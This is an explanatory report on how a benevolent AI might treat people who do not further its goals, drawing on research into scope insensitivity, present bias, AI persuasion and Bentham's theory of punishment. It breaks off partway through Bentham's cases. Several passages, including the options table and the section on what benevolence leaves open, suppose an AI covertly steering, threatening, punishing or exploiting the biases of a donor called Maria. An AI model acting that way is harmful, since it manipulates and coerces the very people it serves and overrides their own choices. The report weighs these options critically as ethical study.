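# How a benevolent AI should treat people who do not act on its goals, given human bounded rationality and scope insensitivity

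## The question and the ideas it rests on

A benevolent AI aims at the good of everyone, counted impartially. Much of that good may depend on what people do with their money, work and time. Some people who could further the AI's goal will not do so, and this report calls them non-helpers, whatever their reason. How a benevolent AI should treat non-helpers is an ethical question, but psychology and economics also matter because the answer depends partly on why people fail to help and how they respond to pressure. The question is best known from a 2010 post by Roko, a user of the web forum LessWrong, who argued that a benevolent AI would punish those who did not help.

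People tend to value a benefit at nearly the same amount however many people it reaches (scope insensitivity). They also tend to discount the future steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, so they reverse their plans as the time to act approaches (hyperbolic discounting). A person may therefore accept an AI's aims but fail to help it because she gives too little weight to how many people are affected and to distant outcomes.

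### Maria's £50

Maria can afford to give £50 a month to a health programme abroad, and she agrees that it saves lives. She means to set up a monthly payment but never does.

As described, Maria shares the AI's goal, but a bias or a weak will stops her from acting on it. If she had instead thought about the programme and preferred to spend the money on her family or her own town, she would not share the goal, or would not rank it as the AI does. If she would gladly pay for whatever saves the most lives, but had never heard of the programme and could not work out which of a hundred charities does any good, she would not know what would help. Her bank record would be the same in all three cases, with no payment on it.

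Economists draw a similar division. In *A Behavioral Approach to Law and Economics*, Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler described real people as departing from the standard economic model through bounded rationality, bounded willpower and bounded self-interest, and advised treating these as separate problems. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) organised Richard Thaler's work in much the same way, under cognitive limitations, self-control problems and social preferences. The distinction between not knowing and not managing to act applies well to Maria. The third category fits her only loosely, because bounded self-interest means caring about others more than the model supposes, whereas the Maria who keeps her money cares about distant strangers less than the AI does.

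Research on charity shows that disagreement and ignorance both occur, often in the same person. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) reports a study in which 404 Americans saw six pairs of donation options, with one option in each pair more effective than the other. Some participants rated where they would give and others rated which option they believed did more good, on a scale from 1 (definitely the less effective option) to 7 (definitely the more effective one). Within each group, some first read an explanation of which option was better and why. The explanation should shift donations toward the more effective option if ignorance is the obstacle, but donations should lag behind beliefs even after the explanation if the obstacle is preference.

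On the choice between disaster relief and work on recurring health problems, the explanation raised the average donation answer from 2.75 to 5.38, which points to a mistaken belief. On the choice between a local and a foreign health charity, people who had read the explanation rated the foreign charity 5.66 for effectiveness but only 3.88 as a place to give their own money. Many of them apparently accepted the facts and still preferred to give nearby. People can also greatly misjudge effectiveness. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, 2020) reports that laypeople guessed the best charities helping the global poor are 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts estimated 100 times.

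These studies concern where people give, but Maria's trouble is whether she gives at all. Participants in the six tasks only had to tick a point on a scale, so the experiment could not detect anyone who agrees, intends to give and then delays. A review of the field by Caviola, Schubert and Greene sorted the obstacles to effective giving into motivational and epistemic ones (roughly, not wanting to and not knowing how). If Maria wants to give and knows how, she does not clearly fit either category.

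It is also hard to tell a bias from a difference in values. One of the six tasks set a single identifiable victim against a larger number of unnamed ones. Even without the explanation, participants rated helping the larger number at 5.97 for effectiveness, yet their own donation answers averaged 3.91. They could have preferred to help the one person they could picture, or their feelings could have failed to scale with the number of victims. Donors may not see such choices as mistakes. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) report a study by Jonathan Berman and colleagues in which most participants thought a donor named Mary should choose the charity that spoke to her heart, although they knew that another would do more good. An AI that classed every such choice as an error would impose a standard that most of these people do not hold.

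### What the AI could do about her

The options run from doing nothing to doing harm.

| Treatment | In Maria's case | Whom it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | The AI looks for help elsewhere | Nobody |
| Inform | It tells her what £50 buys and how good the evidence is | A Maria who does not know what would help |
| Help her carry out her own plan | With her consent, it prepares the payment for payday and leaves her free to cancel | A Maria who means to pay and keeps putting it off |
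| Reward | It offers her something she values for each month she pays | Any Maria who wants the reward enough |
| Steer covertly | It picks what she sees so that she pays, and does not tell her | Any Maria with the bias it relies on |
| Threaten | It warns her of a loss if she does not pay | Any Maria who believes the warning and minds the loss |
| Punish | It imposes the loss after she has failed to pay | Nobody for the months already gone; perhaps Maria or onlookers later |

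If Maria does not care about the programme, telling her about it or filling in the form for her achieves little, because information and practical help work through her own goals. Rewards, threats and covert steering do not need her agreement, which makes them useful against every kind of non-helper but harder to defend. Schubert and Caviola list information, incentives and nudges (changes in how options are presented that shift choices without removing options or changing prices much) as ways to make giving more effective. One advantage they note is that these can work without changing anyone's fundamental values. This would also be an advantage for an AI, whether its influence was good or bad.

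Some of this is already possible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people chat by text with either an AI model or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to the canvassers gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more. The median conversation took ten minutes. When the researchers offered a new donation decision about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect from either. A conversation like this might get Maria to give £50 once. It is much less clear that it would get her to give every month, and what people do with a £1 bonus is a poor guide to what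 she would do with a standing order.

The same experiments make it harder to separate informing people from steering them. In those on political opinions, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far people's opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to their sense that the other party had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why making more claims is more persuasive. People may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, each claim may add a little, or more claims may raise the chance of making one that matters to the listener. If the first explanation is right, an AI that told Maria only true things could still be moving her through a shortcut in her reasoning.

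### Bounded rationality

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon laid the groundwork for studying such shortcuts in 1955. Economic theory then assumed an "economic man" who knew his surroundings clearly and almost completely, had stable preferences, and could compute which action would serve them best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposes replacing him with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that people actually have. Bounded rationality is decision-making limited by the information, time and computing power a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to Simon's writing of 1957.

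Simon's model begins with the set of actions open to a person and the smaller set that she considers. Each action *a* may lead to various outcomes *s*, and each outcome has a value V(*s*). The classical rule for choice under known risks is to multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability given *a*, add up the results, and take the action with the highest total. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or can, when a choice is at all complex. He suggested a simpler procedure, in which V(*s*) is 1 if an outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The person finds some outcomes with a value of 1, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all have that value. For example, someone selling a house who receives offers one at a time can set an acceptable price and check only whether each offer beats it. Simon tried a similar search on two chess positions and estimated that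 it cut roughly 10²⁴ possible lines of play to fewer than 100.

The usual word for this is satisficing, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe as taking the first result that meets a chosen "aspiration level". Simon's model, though not about charity, suggests two ways for Maria to go wrong. On a tired evening, the payment form may not be among the actions she considers, so she does something else without ever rejecting it. And if she asks only whether she has done something decent this month, £5 in a collecting tin and £50 to a programme that does far more good both score 1, because the scale has only two values.

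Not every limit is a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π. Perfect rationality would require her to compute the digit, which is wasteful if the computing costs more than the prize. If Maria declines to spend her weekends comparing charities for the sake of £50, she may be in the same position, at least when nobody has offered to compare them for her. But Jolls and colleagues stress that shortcuts that serve people well on average still produce systematic errors in particular circumstances. For example, people judge a car accident more likely if they have recently seen one. This matters for the AI because an observer who can predict a mistake can help to prevent it or profit from it.

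Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that machines should not assume that those they deal with are perfectly rational. They add that research on handling irrational agents has focused on adversarial settings, and that it is unclear how well those methods suit cooperation. Maria shares the AI's goals, so a technique for beating a predictable opponent at a game may be the wrong one to use with her.

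### What benevolence leaves open

Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, with each individual's welfare counting equally. It can be demanding. Peter Singer argued in a 1972 essay that it would be wrong to let a child drown to keep one's clothes clean, and utilitarians extend this reasoning to distant strangers whom a donation could save. According to Schubert and Caviola, most people regard donations as praiseworthy but optional. For a utilitarian, the loss when Maria fails to pay is no smaller because it is far away or because she merely omitted to act.

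The same arithmetic applies to what the AI does to Maria. She is one of the people whose good it seeks, so her fear under a threat and her suffering under a penalty are harms, and no utilitarian can count them as good in themselves. But they are harms to only one person, so if threatening her would save several lives and do no other harm, a simple maximiser of total welfare would threaten her. A different AI might aim just as sincerely at everyone's good but refuse to coerce or deceive anyone, much as a doctor can want her patients to get well without thinking she may trick them into treatment. Both AIs are benevolent, since the word describes only what they aim at.

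It also leaves Maria's own good undefined. Covert steering that she never notices may not harm her if her good consists in how her life feels to her, but if her good includes running her own life, the steering harms her even when she is pleased with the result. Two AIs that agreed on all of this could still disagree about the facts, such as how threats affect minds like hers and therefore whether a threat does any good.

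The first of two questions is whether scope insensitivity, hyperbolic discounting and other limits of human reasoning give a benevolent AI more or less reason to threaten, punish or reward people who do not help it. A person who responds weakly to distant outcomes may need a stronger incentive than a perfectly rational person would, but she may also respond weakly to the incentive.

The other is what the AI should do with its knowledge of those limits. It could exploit them, say by showing Maria a photograph of one child because it has learned that she ignores statistics. It could allow for them, by offering her a payment that starts on payday and needs no further decision. Or it could set aside what she now does and act on her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want with full information and no errors of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition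 (CEV) extends this last approach to humanity as a whole. All three might lead to the same £50 a month if Maria means to pay, but they could lead to different outcomes if she would rather spend the money on her family.

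## Scope insensitivity and hyperbolic discounting: how large they are and whether they are errors

Scope insensitivity and hyperbolic discounting could each lead Maria to keep her £50 in the bank, and psychologists and economists have measured both. An AI that wants her help needs to know how strong these tendencies are and whether they are mistakes, because it has a weaker case for correcting a reasonable preference than for correcting an error.

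### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected a damages claim based on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something with no market price. The company hired a group at the Research Triangle Institute to examine the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) tested, among other things, whether people would pay more to save more birds.

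In May and June 1991, recruiters at two malls in Georgia had 1,205 shoppers complete a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl. The shoppers read that birds were dying in ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, one of the main migration routes across the United States, and that a federal rule could force the owners to cover the ponds with wire nets. They then stated the most their household would pay each year, in higher prices, for the nets. Each shopper received one of three versions at random, identical except for the stated number of annual deaths, which was about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

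The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three versions. To express this as an elasticity, suppose that the payment P depends on the number of birds N as P = cNᵉ, where c is a constant. If the exponent e is 1, a hundred times as many birds bring a hundred times the payment. If it is 0, the number makes no difference. The smallest and largest versions give

e = ln(88/80) / ln(200,000/2,000) = 0.095/4.605 ≈ 0.02.

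With that exponent, doubling the number of birds adds about 1.4% to the payment. The averages imply that shoppers valued the first 2,000 birds at $80 and the other 198,000 at $8, or about a thousandth as much per bird.

The estimate is imprecise because individual answers varied widely, from nothing to $1,550. The true difference between the smallest and largest versions could be anything from about −$21 to +$37. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the answers, and the model most favourable to an effect gave averages of $81, $80 and $123, which imply an exponent of about 0.09. They calculated that samples at least twice as large might have made some of the differences statistically significant. A bigger survey could therefore have found a small effect of number, but no effect in these data is close to proportional.

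Exxon's interest in the result is a reason for caution, although Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that the company put no pressure on the team's choice of questions. The questionnaire gives more specific reasons for doubt. It described the three numbers of deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the flyway's 8.5 million birds, so a shopper who attended to the percentages saw three small quantities. In early trials, many people also tried to estimate what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The researchers added wording to prevent this, but anyone who still reasoned that way would have given the same answer in every version, because nets cost the same however many birds they save. The team also excluded 29% of the answers, mostly because shoppers gave no figure or rejected the premise of the question.

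### Paying for an image

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought the wording had little to do with the result. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that people who name a sum for a public cause are expressing their feelings about it in dollars. Those feelings come from a prototype, a mental image of a typical case. The questionnaire makes people picture something like one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their distress at that image determines how much they offer to pay. The image is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die, so the number doesn't affect the payment unless something draws attention to it.

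There is some evidence that the amount people say they would pay reflects how they feel about an issue. Visitors to a San Francisco science museum each judged up to 19 of 37 public issues on one of four measures: what they would pay, how far they supported action, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction a contribution would bring. The four groups ranked the issues in much the same order, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. People also neglect quantity when no money is involved. Those who rate a painful medical procedure afterwards give little weight to how long it lasted, and those who draw conclusions from a sample give little weight to its size.

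Kahneman and colleagues also collected other surveys in which the amount people would pay grew proportionally far less than the size of the problem. McFadden and Leonard asked residents of four western states about protecting one wilderness area or all 57. Jones-Lee and colleagues asked people in Britain about preventing road injuries, Baron and Greene varied the number of lives saved, and Carson and Mitchell varied the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water. The exponents below are calculated from the reported ratios.

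| Survey | Increase in what people would get | Increase in payment | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds in oil ponds | 100 times | 1.10 times | 0.02 |
| McFadden and Leonard, wilderness areas | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Baron and Greene, lives saved | 10 times | No effect found | About 0 |
| Carson and Mitchell, risk of death | About 600 times | 4.0 times | 0.22 |
| Jones-Lee and colleagues, road injuries | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |

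The bird study is at the low end of a range, so a reader who knows only that study will think people are more indifferent to numbers than they usually are. An exponent of 0.2 is still very low, since it means a problem has to become 32 times larger before the payment doubles.

People respond more to quantity when each person sees several quantities, because the comparison shows which ones are large. Even then, they seem to add the size of a problem to how much they care about it, rather than multiply the two. Kahneman and Ritov told people that the population of some species in a coastal preserve had fallen by a given percentage, varying both the species and the percentage, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would divert to restoring it. A larger decline raised the contribution by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied the value of an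 animal by the number lost, a larger decline would have raised the contribution much more for popular species.

Many economists who use these surveys deny that the answers are generally insensitive to scope. Richard Carson, who helped to develop contingent valuation, argued in a 1997 review that most well-designed surveys do find that people will pay more for more of a good. He traced many of the failures to vague descriptions and to cheap methods such as handing questionnaires to shoppers. In a survey that he and colleagues ran on DDT pollution off Los Angeles, people would pay more to restore four species than two. Kahneman and colleagues replied that the two species were obscure fish and the additional ones were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon. People may have offered more because they valued the eagle, rather than because more species would be restored.

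The two sides are partly answering different questions. Carson defended the claim that quantity has some effect, which the table supports, while Kahneman asked whether the effect is as large as consistent preferences would make it. The economist Peter Diamond proposed testing this by checking whether what someone would pay for two things together equals what she would pay for the first plus what she would then pay for the second, having paid for and received the first. The second can be worth much less than the first, so the test does not require an exponent of 1. John Whitehead, another economist who defends the method, accepted in 2016 that a statistically significant difference is not enough. He proposed that researchers report the elasticity and judge whether it is plausible, though there is no agreed figure for what it should be.

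More recent work on charity is consistent with the older surveys. Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris (2023) tried to make donors sensitive to number by asking what they would give to help one person, then progressively larger groups. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, the questions produced a one-time increase in donations, but people did not offer more when the final group was larger.

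### One child, two children, eight children

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that sympathy and help decline as the number of victims grows, an effect called compassion fade, and that the decline may begin with the second victim. If so, the exponent would be below zero, whereas a flat response would have an exponent of zero.

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed Swedish students an appeal with the photograph and story of a hungry seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both. The 208 students who were asked what they would give said an average of 37.7 Swedish crowns for one child and 26.3 for two. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 crowns and could donate some of it, gave an average of 24.5 crowns for one child and 21.5 for two. Students also felt better about giving to one child, and this accounted statistically for the difference in donations.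 In a third experiment, 107 students each saw appeals for one, two and eight children. Their donations fell as the number of children rose, and so did activity in a muscle used for smiling.

The effect was much smaller when the money was real. The drop from 24.5 to 21.5 crowns was significant at the usual threshold only because Västfjäll and colleagues tested for a fall and not for a difference in either direction. A meta-analysis of 41 studies by Butts and colleagues in 2019 found compassion fade on average, but an average of published studies reflects their biases, and several attempts to find the effect have failed. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports two studies in which the number of victims had no detectable influence on feelings or willingness to help, although neither study exactly repeated earlier work. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion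 Collapse Revisited* (2022), nearly 1,200 people in a new version of an experiment by Cameron and Payne felt slightly more compassion for eight children than for one.

The identifiable-victim effect has held up less well in replications. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) defines it as a greater willingness to help when an appeal gives a victim a name, a photograph or a story. Compassion fade, by contrast, concerns the number of victims. A well-known 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to an identified child than to statistical victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication of that experiment, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as a failure with an estimated effect of .000. Maier and colleagues also re-analysed an older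 meta-analysis, correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and found an average correlation of 0.002. A separate replication, with 2,003 Americans, of an experiment by Kogut and Ritov found no sign that people would contribute more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

The evidence for the flat response to numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that people prefer one victim to many. An AI that assumed Maria would give less after hearing about a second child would be relying on weak evidence. It could be more confident that she would not give much more. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, report that neural responses diminish as the number of lives at risk or lost in foreign countries rises. Such a result would fit the idea that feeling does not increase in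 proportion to numbers, but neural responses are only indirect evidence of how people make decisions about money.

Judgments about human extinction involve the largest numbers. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from the second outcome to the third is by far the greater loss, because extinction also removes all future generations. Only about a quarter of participants agreed, and most thought the step from the first to the second was the greater loss. When the researchers told people to suppose that humanity would otherwise have a very long and very good future, about three quarters judged the step to extinction to be the greater loss.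 This suggests that many people were thinking of the individuals who would die in the catastrophe, or had modest hopes for the future, rather than simply being blind to large numbers.

### Whether ignoring the number is a mistake

The shoppers had limited money, so a household that would pay $80 a year for 2,000 birds cannot be expected to pay $8,000 for 200,000. But it could usually find $120, so limited money does not explain why the payment hardly moved. Kahneman and colleagues rejected income as an explanation because the sums were so small. People may instead keep a fixed budget for good causes. If Maria has decided that she can spare only £50 a month, it would not be irrational for her to give the same total for any problem. But a fixed budget should make her more careful about where the £50 goes, and it does not explain why donors in the studies by Caviola and colleagues chose options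 that they themselves rated as less effective.

Another defence applies better to donations than to surveys. A donor should care how much good her own money does, which may not depend on the size of the problem. If £50 buys the same treatment whether a thousand people are ill or a million, Maria has no reason to give more in the second case. The Swedish students also had no clear reason to give more for Rokia and Moussa than for Rokia alone, since the same sum would be shared between the two. In those cases, the defence makes it reasonable to give the same amount when more people are in need, but not to give less. It does not apply to the bird study, which asked people to value the whole outcome, with all the nets in place.

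Additional units of some goods are also worth less as the quantity rises. In a LessWrong discussion titled *scope insensitivity*, a commenter pointed out that a small group of saved birds may soon breed until it fills its habitat, so saving many more at the start makes less difference. The same commenter observed that research has not established how sensitive to scope even self-described utilitarians are, or how sensitive people should be. For someone who cares about the survival of a species, 2,000 and 200,000 deaths out of 8.5 million may be nearly equivalent, because both leave the species safe. This reasoning does not apply to road injuries, since the third person hurt in a crash is hurt as badly as the first, yet people in Britain would pay only 29% more to prevent three times as many injuries.

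People may also give partly for their own satisfaction, which economists call a warm glow. If Maria wants to feel that she has done her part, and one gift is enough for her to feel it fully, the number of people helped makes no difference to that feeling. This can account for almost any flat response, including those in the table. Someone who gives for the glow is making no error about her own goal, even though it differs from the AI's. But the glow cannot be the only motive of people who sincerely say they want to save as many lives as possible. If they learned that their payments did not depend on the number of lives, they would have a reason of their own to change them.

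Some philosophers doubt that benefits to separate people can be added up, but in most of the surveys this doubt is no reason to ignore the additional people helped. John Taurek argued in 1977 that when a rescuer can save either one person or five, the five do not have a stronger claim just because there are more of them, since no one suffers the sum of their deaths. A donor who accepted this could give to one named child over several unnamed ones without making an arithmetic mistake. But Taurek was writing about conflicts, in which saving some people means losing others. In most of the surveys, the larger programme does everything the smaller one does and also helps more people, whose claims do not conflict with anyone else's. Many shoppers are also unlikely to have held Taurek's view, since ordinary people generally rate helping the larger number as more effective.

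The strongest evidence of error is that people respond more to quantities when experiments show them several to compare. If the shoppers had considered the matter and judged 200,000 birds to be worth barely more than 2,000, seeing both figures should not change their answers. The effect of comparison suggests that a person who sees one figure alone often neglects it because she cannot tell whether it is large, not because she has decided it is unimportant. It is harder to say how much a comparison should change her answer, which is part of the general problem of distinguishing a bias from a preference.

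### Discounting and reversed plans

A person can care less about later outcomes and still be consistent. In the standard economic model, each additional day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A person who discounts in this way may be very impatient, but she will not change her mind just because time passes. If she prefers £70 in 37 days to £50 in 30 days, then after 30 days, when the choice is between £50 at once and £70 in a week, she will still prefer the £70.

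Many people, and many animals, do not behave like this. The psychologist James Mazur found in the 1980s that the choices of pigeons fitted a hyperbola,

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is the present value and k measures how steeply value falls. Suppose that k is 0.1 per day, which is steeper than most people's but keeps the numbers simple. Viewed from a month away, £50 in 30 days is worth 50/(1 + 3) = £12.50, and £70 in 37 days is worth 70/(1 + 3.7) = £14.89. The person plans to wait for the £70. When the 30 days have passed, the £50 is available at once and is worth £50, while the £70 is a week away and is worth 70/1.7 = £41.18. She takes the £50. Her preference switches when the smaller reward is seven and a half days away, although nothing about the two rewards has changed.

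Economists usually prefer a simpler formula, which David Laibson made popular in a 1997 paper, *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. A person values a stream of experiences u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which applies equally to each period. The factor β measures present bias and applies once to everything in the future. If β is 1, there is no present bias and plans are stable. If β is 0.8, it reduces the weight of every later pleasure or pain by a fifth.

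This describes Maria's trouble with the form quite well. Suppose completing it causes her 10 units of bother that day, being a donor will bring her 100 units of satisfaction later, and she loses 1 of those units for each week she waits. If β is 0.8 and we ignore δ, completing the form today is worth −10 + 0.8 × 100 = 70, and completing it next week is worth 0.8 × (99 − 10) = 71.2, so she decides to wait. Next week she faces the same comparison and puts it off again, even though she still thinks the form is worth completing.

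Whether Maria ever completes the form depends on whether she can predict her own behavior, a distinction that Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin developed in 1999. A naive Maria believes each time that she will do it next week, so she never does it. A sophisticated Maria has the same β but knows that she will be tempted again. She would accept a delay of two weeks, which is worth 70.4, but not one of three weeks, which is worth 69.6. She sees that putting the form off today would mean waiting at least three weeks, so she completes it today. She may also want a commitment device, an arrangement by which people bind their own later choices, which the naive Maria sees no need for.

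In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found what looks like naivety among members of American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when a pass would have let them in for $10. Overconfidence about future exercise is a natural explanation, though some members may have chosen the contract because they hoped it would be easier to go if each visit cost nothing extra.

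### How strong present bias is

In the example, Maria puts off the form only if β is below about 0.91, and the estimates of β fall on both sides of that value.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles in which people divided a reward or a task between an earlier and a later date. The average β was between about 0.95 and 0.97. Money showed less present bias than other rewards, although the difference shrank after correcting for selective reporting. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, pooled 81 estimates from a wider range of methods and found considerably more bias, with an average β of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They also found signs that researchers had over-reported present bias, and correcting for this gave an overall β of 0.87. Both reviews find present bias on average, and less of it for money, but they differ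 considerably on its size, probably because they cover different methods.

*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared choices about money and effort in the same people. Students divided tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. On the day itself, they moved work to the later date. The estimated β was 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money. The gap makes sense because work is unpleasant when one does it, while a student who receives $20 today may not spend and enjoy it until later.

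For Maria, effort is the more relevant measure, because the form is a chore. With a β of 0.97 she would complete it at once. With a β of 0.89 she would prefer to wait a week, and a naive Maria would go on waiting. A modest bias can thus keep her from ever completing the form if she can do it at any time and each delay does little harm. The same bias would hardly matter if she faced a firm deadline. Both values of β are averages, however, and some people show no present bias at all.

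### Whether discounting of this kind is a mistake

A reward that lies in the future may never arrive. Peter Sozou showed in 1998, in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates*, that this alone can produce a hyperbola. Suppose that in each short interval there is a constant risk λ that the promised reward will be lost. If a person knows λ, the chance that the reward survives a delay D is e^(−λD), and she should discount exponentially. But suppose that she does not know λ, and that her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Her overall chance of receiving the reward is then the average over all possible risks,

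∫ e^(−λD) (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kD),

which is Mazur's formula. The reasoning behind it is that a reward which has survived a long time is probably one that faces a low risk, so additional delay matters less.

Sozou's argument makes the shape of the curve reasonable, but it does not justify every reversal. If the person who planned to wait for £70 sees 30 days pass without either reward disappearing, she should conclude that the risk is probably lower than she feared. This revision multiplies the value of both rewards by the same factor, 4. The £50 is then worth £50 and the £70 is worth £59.57, so she should keep to her plan. A rational person who faces one unknown risk and learns from experience therefore discounts hyperbolically when asked about several delays on a single day, but does not reverse her choice later. The argument justifies a reversal only if the later choice carries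 some new risk, or if the person has learned nothing in the meantime. It fits an experiment in which people doubt that the researcher will pay them, but it fits Maria's form badly, since she has no reason to think that next week's form will be less trouble.

*Myopia and Discounting*, by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, offers a defence that also covers reversals. It models a person who is perfectly patient but cannot see clearly what future events will be worth to her. She forms a noisy estimate of each event's value and, as a good statistician would, shrinks it towards her prior expectation. The further off the event, the noisier the estimate and the more she shrinks it. If her prior expectation is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay D, the weight she gives to her estimate is again 1/(1 + kD), where k is the noise variance added per unit of delay divided by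 the variance of events' true values. She therefore behaves as if she discounted the future, although she cares about it as much as the present. She also reverses her plans systematically, because she can judge events more accurately as they get closer. This is bounded rationality in Simon's sense, and the only change she would want to make to herself is to foresee the value of future events more accurately.

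Imperfect foresight also helps to explain why people treat money and effort differently. They know what £70 is, but may have only a vague idea of how tedious next Tuesday's work will be. Imperfect foresight is less able to explain the demand for commitment. A person who foresees the future imperfectly should not want to bind herself, because her later self will know more. In the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 59% of students chose to be bound by their earlier plan when this was free, which suggests that many saw the later choice as a temptation rather than as better informed. Few would pay even a small price to be bound, so the temptation may have been weak, or they may have underestimated it.

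If Maria asks for help keeping to her plan, she herself considers the delay a failure. If she puts off the form and is content with that, the AI cannot tell from the delay alone whether she was short-sighted or had come to see the matter more clearly.

Hyperbolic discounting also does not explain why people neglect the distant future. It makes people favor now over soon, but the curve flattens at longer delays. Suppose someone initially discounts at 5% a year. Under exponential discounting, a benefit in 100 years keeps less than 1% of its value, while under hyperbolic discounting with k at 0.05 per year, it keeps about 17%, some 25 times as much. If an AI wanted Maria's help for people not yet born, the hyperbolic shape of her discounting would therefore be a smaller obstacle than her steady impatience, her doubts about whether the help would arrive, or her weak response to how many of them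 there will be.

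## When it is right to punish or blame someone for not helping

Present bias may explain why Maria has not paid, and scope insensitivity may explain why the number of lives at stake does not make her act sooner. These explanations do not necessarily excuse her, and whether the AI may punish or blame her depends partly on what punishment is for.

Retributivists think wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they have done, even if nobody behaves better as a result. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that all punishment is an evil in itself, justified only when it prevents a greater evil. It prevents harm by changing the offender's will, by taking away her power to offend, or by setting an example to others. Bentham accepted that people take satisfaction in seeing an offender suffer,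 and he counted this as a benefit. But he held that nobody should punish for that reason alone, because the pleasure is never as great as the offender's pain.

A utilitarian AI would have to reason as Bentham did. It would have fewer uses for punishment than a state has, because Maria's failing is that she does nothing. A state can stop a burglar's crimes by locking him up, but locking up Maria would not produce £50 a month. Punishing her could help only by changing her mind or other people's.

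People often punish out of anger. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that an AI need not do so. He imagined someone punching an AI in the nose. A human would hit back by instinct, which evolved because people are less likely to hit someone who will retaliate. Evolved instincts are complicated and do not appear in software by accident, so Yudkowsky wrote that a young AI might choose to retaliate but would not feel the need to. Retaliation would be "just another subgoal", pursued only when it served the AI's final goals. The AI would also have little reason to give itself the instinct, which might let it react 1% faster but would make it retaliate even when this defeated its own purposes.

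Yudkowsky thought retaliation would usually cause an AI more trouble than it was worth, partly because onlookers would turn on a machine that hit a person. He did not rule out that it could be useful, but he wanted no Friendly AI to try it even if it looked like a good idea. His example is an attack, so it concerns an AI's motives and not how to treat people who fail to help. His argument is also weaker for an AI that learns from human writing, which contains much revenge. Yudkowsky allowed that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from literature.

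### Bentham's four cases

Bentham's chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* lists four kinds of case in which punishment is wrong. It is groundless if there is no harm to prevent, inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm, unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, and needless if something less harmful would work as well. Whether punishing Maria is wrong depends on why she does not help, which could be delay, disagreement or ignorance.

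Punishment is groundless when an act harms nobody or does more good than harm. For a utilitarian, the people Maria's £50 would have helped are worse off whether she disagrees, delays or does not know about the programme, so the penalty has a ground in all three cases. It has the least ground if she disagrees, because she then spends the money on her family, and the good this does counts too. If the £50 keeps her sister from losing her flat, it may even do more good than it would abroad. If Maria delays or does not know, the money may do very little in her account.

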